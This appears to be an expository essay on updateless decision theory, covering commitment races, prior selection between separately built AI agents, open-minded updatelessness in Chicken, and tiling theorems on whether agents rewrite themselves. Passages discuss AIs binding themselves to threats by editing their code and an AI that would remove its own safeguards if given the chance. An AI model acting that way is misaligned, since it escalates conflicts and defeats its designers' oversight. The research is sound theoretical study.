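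Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences can race to make such commitments. They make threats when they expect the other side to yield, and they yield to threats they believe. Each therefore gains by committing first, even if that leaves it less time to think. Being first depends on what an agent has worked out when it commits, not on clock time. A driver who has made no commitment loses the race once it works out that the other driver is committed to going straight, even if neither car has moved.

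Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, because it fixes the agent's response to every situation. In a game of Chicken, an updateless driver whose policy is to go straight doesn't need to throw out the steering wheel to prove it if the other driver can predict the policy. Agents that expect to meet good predictors therefore have a reason to settle on a prior early, before they have thought much about game theory.

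Kokotajlo gives an example of how this could go wrong. Two AIs think briefly about bullying, and each then modifies itself to punish bullies heavily. One counts it as bullying to demand more than Nash's bargaining rule (the rule behind Geometric UDT) allows. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Many years later they meet and end up at war.

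The two rules can differ a lot. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of a resource, but B can use only 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each, which maximizes the product of their gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, two-thirds of the most that each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B to Nash's, their demands add up to about 117 units. Each sees the other as a bully, although both could reasonably have chosen either rule.

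One objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that a program could bind itself by altering its own code, whereas people find it hard to make a lifelong commitment on a whim. An AI might also have less reason to worry about its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't sure the problem is a big one, but recalls once resolving to be updateless from then on, and is now glad the resolution wasn't binding.

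### Learning before committing

*Pitfalls of building UDT agents* gives the opposite advice. It argues that an agent should keep updating at least until it knows what its designers know. If it stops earlier, it will make sacrifices for worlds that its designers already know are not the actual one, and no later evidence will end those sacrifices. The essay considers this a failure of alignment even if the agent is powerful enough to bear the losses.

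According to the essay, a capable agent would choose to become updateless about future events, but there is no strong reason for it to undo updates it has already made. Suppose an agent sees Monday's coin land heads and becomes updateless on Tuesday, using its current posterior as its fixed prior. If Omega offers a mugging on Wednesday's coin, the agent pays, because its prior still gives each result a probability of one half. The agent refuses a mugging on Monday's coin, because its prior already reflects that the coin landed heads.

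To keep the agent from committing too soon, its designers could deny it access to its own code during the learning period or choose a prior that makes it cautious about changing itself. The essay also predicts that agents that commit too early won't become the most powerful, partly because an ignorant agent that edits its own code will probably damage itself.

That prediction is hard to assess, because committing early can also benefit the agent. If an opponent commits to going straight while the agent is still learning, the agent has to swerve. Soto's trade-off between learning and strategic value thus applies to when an agent fixes its prior. The essay's advice is most convincing when the agent will meet few good predictors before it has caught up with its designers.

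### Clashes between separately built agents

Even well-timed commitments can conflict if the agents have different priors or misjudge each other. Suppose two companies each build an updateless driver. Each driver's prior gives a 95% chance that the other will swerve for anyone whose policy is to go straight, and a 5% chance that it will go straight regardless. Going straight then has an expected value of −0.5, compared with −1 for swerving. Both drivers follow the best policy under their own priors by going straight, and each loses 10.

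*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) studies this kind of risk for AI systems from different developers. Game theorists usually assume that players share a prior over one another's private information, such as what each player wants. But separate developers have no particular reason to give their agents the same prior, and the agents' private information is hard to learn by observation.

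In Clifton's example, an agent called Threatener threatens to harm another, called Target, unless Target hands over resources. Threatener may have bound itself to carry out the threat, or it may be bluffing. Suppose Target loses 10 if it gives in and 100 if Threatener carries out the threat. Target gives in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 10%. Suppose also that Target puts this chance at 5%, but Threatener believes that Target puts it at 20%. Threatener binds itself because it expects Target to give in, but Target refuses and Threatener carries out the threat.

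If both agents had used 20%, Target would have given in. If both had used 5%, Threatener would have had no reason to bind itself. Neither result is especially fair to Target, but nobody carries out a threat in either case.

The developers could avoid the problem by building one agent together. If that is too demanding, Clifton suggests that they agree on a method for setting a common prior in the most dangerous situations. The developers could agree in advance on a measure of fit, and the agents would use whichever probability best fits the data they have both seen. Averaging the probabilities that the agents report would not work, because Target gains by understating its own.

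One reader objected that developers who can coordinate this closely could tell their agents whom they are dealing with, which would remove most of the difficulty. Another thought developers might be able to agree on some things but not on every situation the agents could meet. For updateless agents, the agreement would also have to cover the starting weights of the branches, since shared data don't change those. Companies would then be doing something close to what Jeffreys had in mind for scientists, which was to choose a prior by international agreement.

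### Why no prior wins every game

Even with an agreement, the question of which prior to use would remain, and no prior does best against every opponent. With these payoffs, Kosoy's rock loses nothing against an ideal driver but crashes against another rock, while two ideal drivers who flip a coin each lose 0.5 on average.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Kosoy also sketches a kind of agent whose prior affects how hard it bargains. The agent first tries for the best outcome it considers possible, then gradually lowers its demands until some group of agents can guarantee itself a result. An agent that lowers its demands slowly tends to get more from one that lowers them quickly. If two agents lower their demands at similar speeds, they reach an outcome that neither could improve without hurting the other. If their speeds differ too much, the outcome can be worse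 for both. Kosoy describes the work as half-baked and, while explaining it, withdraws an earlier claim that such agents always avoid waste.

If this is right, a designer who chooses a prior also chooses a bargaining position. An agent whose prior leads it to expect others to yield does well against agents that do yield and badly against agents like itself. A designer can't judge such a prior without some idea of which other agents exist, and may not think to consider this.

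### Alice and the reckless opponent

In *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game of Chicken to ask what an updateless agent should do about a possibility that was missing from its prior. Alice faces an opponent who moves first and can predict her policy perfectly. A normal opponent goes straight if Alice's policy is to swerve in response, and swerves if her policy is to go straight regardless. Alice loses nothing by always going straight against this opponent.

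A reckless opponent goes straight whatever Alice's policy is. If Alice's prior gives this type probability p, always going straight is worth −10p. The policy of swerving whenever the opponent goes straight is worth −1, because both types then go straight and Alice swerves. She should therefore adopt the second policy if p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice's prior contains only the normal opponent. She adopts the policy of always going straight and expects the opponent to swerve, but the opponent goes straight too. She then thinks for the first time that some opponents might be reckless. This is an example of awareness growth, which means thinking of a possibility that the prior did not contain. She can't use Bayes's rule to work out what to do next, because it can only revise the probability of a hypothesis that already has one.

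A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its original policy, so Alice crashes. If Alice instead discovers that a rule of the game makes the prescribed action impossible, her policy no longer gives her an action she can take. She could follow the closest policy that is still possible, but she would need a way to measure closeness.

An open-minded agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of the new possibility. It then follows the best policy under that prior that is consistent with its past actions. If Alice decides that she should have considered the two types equally likely, going straight is worth −5, so she swerves.

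Open-mindedness differs from updating. Suppose Alice decides instead that she should have given reckless opponents a probability of 5%. Going straight is then worth −0.5, so she goes straight. But a normal opponent would have predicted this and swerved, so the one in front of her must be reckless. Alice accepts a certain crash because the same policy makes normal opponents swerve in the other branches. An updating agent would swerve under either prior.

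| Alice's policy after the discovery | Against a normal opponent | Against a reckless opponent | Value if 50% are reckless | Value if 5% are reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

### Exploiting an open mind

If Alice will swerve once she thinks of reckless opponents, a normal opponent can take advantage of this. It predicts that going straight will make her think of them, so it goes straight and she swerves. Alice loses 1 to an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent can gain at the agent's expense by making it aware of something.

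They also define a more guarded agent, which revises its policy only if doing so can't make it exploitable. Otherwise, it keeps to a policy that was acceptable before the discovery. In this game, the guarded Alice has to go straight. A normal opponent then swerves for her, but if she thinks half of all opponents are reckless, going straight is worth −5, compared with −1 for swerving.

No policy is both unexploitable and best under that revised prior. The two types of opponent make the same move, so Alice can't respond to them differently. Going straight deters the normal opponent but makes her crash into the reckless one. Macé and colleagues would rather follow the revised prior and accept being exploited, because they think the guarded agent gives too much priority to avoiding exploitation.

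Their position has a reasonable defence. If Alice had been aware of both types from the start, with the same even prior, she would have chosen to swerve and normal opponents would have gone straight, so the discovery leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have. A critic of the proposal replied that this doesn't end commitment races, because agents can still race to do things others haven't thought of, hoping to change the priors those others reconstruct.

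How well this tactic works depends on the rule for setting the revised prior. If Alice's rule gives reckless opponents 5%, she goes straight even after the discovery, so a normal opponent has nothing to gain by causing it. The principle of indifference is much easier to manipulate. Suppose the loss from a crash is only 1.25, so that Alice swerves if the chance of a reckless opponent is above 0.8. If she becomes aware of one reckless type, that chance rises to only one half. But if an opponent can make her aware of five reckless types, their combined probability is 5/6, and she swerves.

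### Setting the weight of a new hypothesis

Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule, awareness growth should not change the relative probabilities of the old hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and an agent gives a new one 0.25. The old ones fall to 0.45 and 0.30, so their ratio is still 3 to 2. The rule does not determine how large the new probability should be. In Alice's game there is only one old hypothesis, so there is no ratio to preserve, and the rule permits both going straight and swerving.

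Philosophers have also criticised the rule's requirement to preserve the ratios between the probabilities of old hypotheses. Macé and colleagues report that Mahtani (2021) and Steele and Stefánsson (2021) argued that awareness growth can be evidence about the old hypotheses. For example, suppose Alice knows of one factory that makes patient and hasty drivers in equal numbers, so she gives each kind a probability of 0.5. She then realises that there may be a second factory that makes only hasty drivers, and that she should have considered each factory an equally likely source. Patient drivers now have a probability of 0.25 and hasty ones 0.75. The ratio has changed from 1:1 to 1:3, and it would be a mistake to keep the old one.

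Another approach is to reserve some probability at the start for hypotheses that nobody has thought of yet. A new hypothesis then takes its weight from this catch-all, and the old weights stay the same. Suppose Alice had given normal opponents 0.8 and reserved 0.2. Counting only the two known types, if reckless opponents receive 0.05 from the reserve, going straight is worth −0.5 and swerving −0.85, so going straight is better. If they receive 0.15, the values are −1.5 and −0.95, so swerving is better. The reserve therefore limits the weight of the new hypothesis but doesn't determine her decision.

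A catch-all is harder for an updateless agent to handle than for an updating one. An updating agent can often work with the relative probabilities of the hypotheses it knows. An updateless agent is supposed to rank policies over the whole prior, but it can't calculate what a policy would earn under the unknown hypotheses because the catch-all doesn't specify their predictions. It could leave the probability reserved for the catch-all out of the calculation, as in the example, but then it behaves as if a hypothesis can't matter until the agent thinks of it.

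Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed open-minded Bayesianism, a scheme for adding new hypotheses while learning. Sterkenburg and de Heide later proved that the scheme loses a standard Bayesian guarantee that if an agent's hypotheses include the true one, its predictions will converge to those of the true hypothesis. They also proposed a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

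Adding hypotheses after seeing the data is dangerous because they can be made to fit it. Suppose a fair coin has been flipped 20 times, and someone proposes that its flips follow a fixed sequence that begins with those 20 results. The fair-coin hypothesis gives the results a probability of about one in a million, while the new hypothesis gives them a probability of 1. Even if the revised prior gives the fair coin 0.5 and the new hypothesis only 0.001, the new hypothesis ends up about 2,000 times as probable. The next flip refutes it half the time, but someone can then propose another sequence that fits all 21 flips, so the agent could go on believing one false hypothesis after another.

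Choosing the newcomer's weight carefully may be a better safeguard than refusing it any credit for flips that came before the proposal. Refusing credit doesn't fit open-minded updatelessness very well, because the open-minded agent is supposed to act as though the hypothesis had been in its prior from the start. The weight should reflect that the proposer could have named any of a million sequences. Under a simplicity prior, a sequence that begins with 20 arbitrary results usually needs about 20 extra bits to specify, which reduces its weight by a factor of about a million and cancels the advantage it gets from matching those results.

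### Reconstructing a starting prior

The philosopher Christopher Meacham proposed a decision theory close to open-minded updatelessness, although it was not about awareness growth. His agent estimates the credences it started with and follows the plan that had the highest expected utility under them. To extend this to Alice, we have to interpret her starting credences as the ones she should have had, because her actual ones did not include reckless opponents.

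To reconstruct such a prior, Alice must set aside what she has observed while keeping what she has understood. She thought of reckless opponents because she saw one go straight. She now has to decide how likely they were before she saw it, without raising her estimate because of what she saw. If she does raise it for that reason, she is updating, and normal opponents will learn that they can make her swerve. Critics doubt that evidence and understanding can be cleanly separated.

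The line is even harder to draw for mathematical facts. An agent might think of a theorem for the first time and find its proof at the same moment. To be open-minded, it would need the probability it should have given the theorem without the proof. There is no agreed method for setting such probabilities, which is a problem for every proposal for updatelessness about mathematics, as it was for the mugging on a digit of pi.

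Macé and colleagues leave the choice of principles open but mention indifference, simplicity and naturalness as candidates. They also suggest that Alice could consider how her opponents came to exist, since evolution might have led some agents to prefer crashing. They hope that an agent could adopt better principles as it finds them, because an early AI might start with a prior not based on any reasonable principle. But they say it is unclear whether such principles exist.

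This permits a larger kind of change than awareness growth does. Suppose Alice first relies on indifference and assigns reckless opponents a probability of one half. After more reflection, she decides that the study of evolution is a better guide and lowers the probability to 5%. Her best policy changes from swerving to going straight, even though she has seen nothing new and thought of no new type of opponent. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one contributor to the original proposal said that revision through "philosophy" had been part of the idea from the beginning.

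A designer who allows such revisions no longer has to get the prior right at the first attempt. But the agent's choice of policy then depends on its principles for revising the prior, and it needs some way to tell a better principle from one that an opponent has persuaded it to adopt. An agent that can revise its principles may also decide that it would be better off without that ability.

### Whether an updateless agent would rewrite itself

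An agent's design "tiles" if an agent with that design does not want to change it. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's plan for a project on the subject, explains why this matters for safety. If an AI would remove its own safeguards given the chance, its designers are in effect working against it and must make sure it never gets the chance.

Updateless agents look like good candidates for tiling because they already do what they would have committed to do, but in 2024 Demski knew of no theorem that confirmed this. A reader of the essay thought the conjecture was probably false, because an agent's decision to rewrite itself today might be correlated with the decisions of other humans, while its successor's decision in a thousand years might be correlated with those of other superintelligences. The agent might then prefer to settle the matter today. Demski replied that tiling always depends on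 assumptions, so the useful question is which assumptions rule out such cases.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove several results that they describe as mathematical sketches. Earlier work mostly studied agents that prove theorems about their successors, for which Löb's theorem, a result in logic, is an obstacle. The agents in this paper avoid that obstacle by maximising expected utility instead.

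In this model, a self-modifying action fixes what the agent will do in some other situation. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. For example, a robot might only pretend to solder its own circuits. Replacing every self-modification with its counterpart and writing the forced responses directly into the policy gives a policy that behaves identically without any self-modification.

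Their first theorem is about agents that choose a whole policy at once. It assumes fairness, which here means that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent behaves, not on whether it modified itself to behave that way. A self-modifying policy then has the same expected utility as one that produces the same behavior without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers the self-modifying one, though it might be indifferent between the two.

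Fairness can fail in Chicken. Suppose the other driver can see whether a car has a steering wheel but can't predict what a driver with a steering wheel will do. Throwing out the wheel then makes the other driver swerve, but silently resolving to go straight does not, even though the agent drives the same way in both cases. An agent in this position has a good reason to modify itself. The theorem assumes fairness, so it doesn't cover the situation that starts commitment races.

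### Trusting a choice before knowing what it is

Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with the first theorem, because a real agent can't work out its whole policy at once and has to do more thinking when it faces a new situation. A useful theorem should explain how the agent can trust its later decisions before it knows what they will be.

They therefore turned to Dai's original version of updateless decision theory, which chooses each action separately. As in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, such an agent can fail to coordinate its actions, and it would then gain by rewriting itself to choose them together. The second theorem assumes that these failures never happen, which the paper itself calls "a bold and unjustifiable assumption".

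The third theorem replaces this with more detailed assumptions. Suppose action m forces response r in a later situation, and m′ is its harmless twin. The argument that m can't beat every ordinary action has four steps:

1. By a finer version of fairness, m is worth the same as m′ followed by r.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any response later.
3. The agent expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later response to whatever a search for the best combination would select.
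4. The agent is certain that its normal decision rule will select that response, so an ordinary action now is worth at least as much as m.

The theorem also requires each self-modification to change the response in only one situation and not to trigger further self-modifications. According to the paper, researchers can probably relax this limit but not remove it. An agent never finishes seeing the consequences of a permanent modification, so it can't learn from experience whether modifications of that kind are a good idea.

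Step 3 is the most demanding. Even without knowing which response it will choose, the agent must estimate that response's value at least as highly as it would if it knew. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a later attempt to improve on the theorem, describes it as requiring a coherent prior and logical omniscience, meaning the agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows. *Understanding Trust* doesn't list its assumptions in those terms, but its nested expectations require an agent that can reason about its own probabilities without error.

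All the values in these theorems are expected utilities under the agent's own prior. An agent that obeys the lizards of Lizard World could meet every condition and would then have no wish to stop. So the theorems help a designer keep a good prior in place, but a bad prior would be just as secure. They also don't refute Demski's earlier suspicion that a broad prior would lead an agent to rewrite itself. A broad prior includes worlds that reward agents for the way they are built, and if those worlds have enough weight, the fairness assumption is false.

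### Weakening the assumptions

*Understanding Trust* ends with ideas for agents that can't work out every consequence of their beliefs. A logical inductor is a natural starting point, but its early beliefs are poor, and size is also an obstacle. When such an agent thinks for longer, it learns a whole set of new probabilities, and a statement listing them all is far longer than any statement to which the inductor has yet given a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this size problem, and Demski and colleagues conjecture that it could lead to a tiling theorem if it met some further conditions. An earlier result by Eisenstat covers a limited case.

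A second paper by Demski in 2025 changed the model of self-modification. The first treated self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are certain. In the second, every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, which is more realistic for a machine that could damage itself by accident. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

*Tiling Without Omniscience* addresses step 3. It allows the agent's estimate of its later choice to fall short by ε, and shows that self-modification can then look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. The other steps don't magnify the error. If the agent repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns from the results, the average error shrinks towards zero.

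This version still needs an assumption about how the agent's choices are related. Suppose one action is worth 0.9 if the agent responds well in another situation and 0.2 if it responds badly, while a second action is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same two cases. The first action is better whichever response the agent gives. But if the agent always responds badly when it takes the first action and well when it takes the second, the actions are worth 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent prefers the second. To exclude such cases, the theorem assumes that the agent's responses in different situations are statistically independent. This is a strong assumption for an updateless agent, because the best-known successes of such agents come from links between branches.

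The paper offers two ways to drop independence. The agent can check that the action it takes is best for every later response, and accept that its policy may not be the best overall. If the designer insists on the best policy, the agent has to explore its environment. Exploration is risky when some actions can't be undone, as it was for the agents that Leike and Hutter studied.

A guarantee about averages is also less reassuring for self-modification than for prediction. Suppose the error is 1 in each of the first 100 rounds and zero in every later round. After 10,000 rounds, the average error is 0.01. But an agent that rewrote itself badly in round 50 would be a different agent in later rounds, and might have lost the ability to learn from its mistake. The designer would need to keep the agent away from its own code during the early rounds, much as *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* recommends.

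None of these theorems covers an agent whose prior can grow, because they all assume a fixed list of situations and a fixed prior. Alice's discovery changes both. Demski's project plan proposes future work that would build on open-minded updatelessness so that one agent could trust another whose prior it doesn't yet know.

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would choose to close its mind only if at least one of three conditions held. Staying open-minded might take too much computation. The agent might expect further reflection to lead it to beliefs or preferences it now rejects. Or other agents might treat it better if it were closed-minded, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. Commitment races make the last condition likely. If Alice's opponents can predict a fixed policy but not the results of her future reflection, she gains by giving up reflection, and her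 prior then stays as it is.
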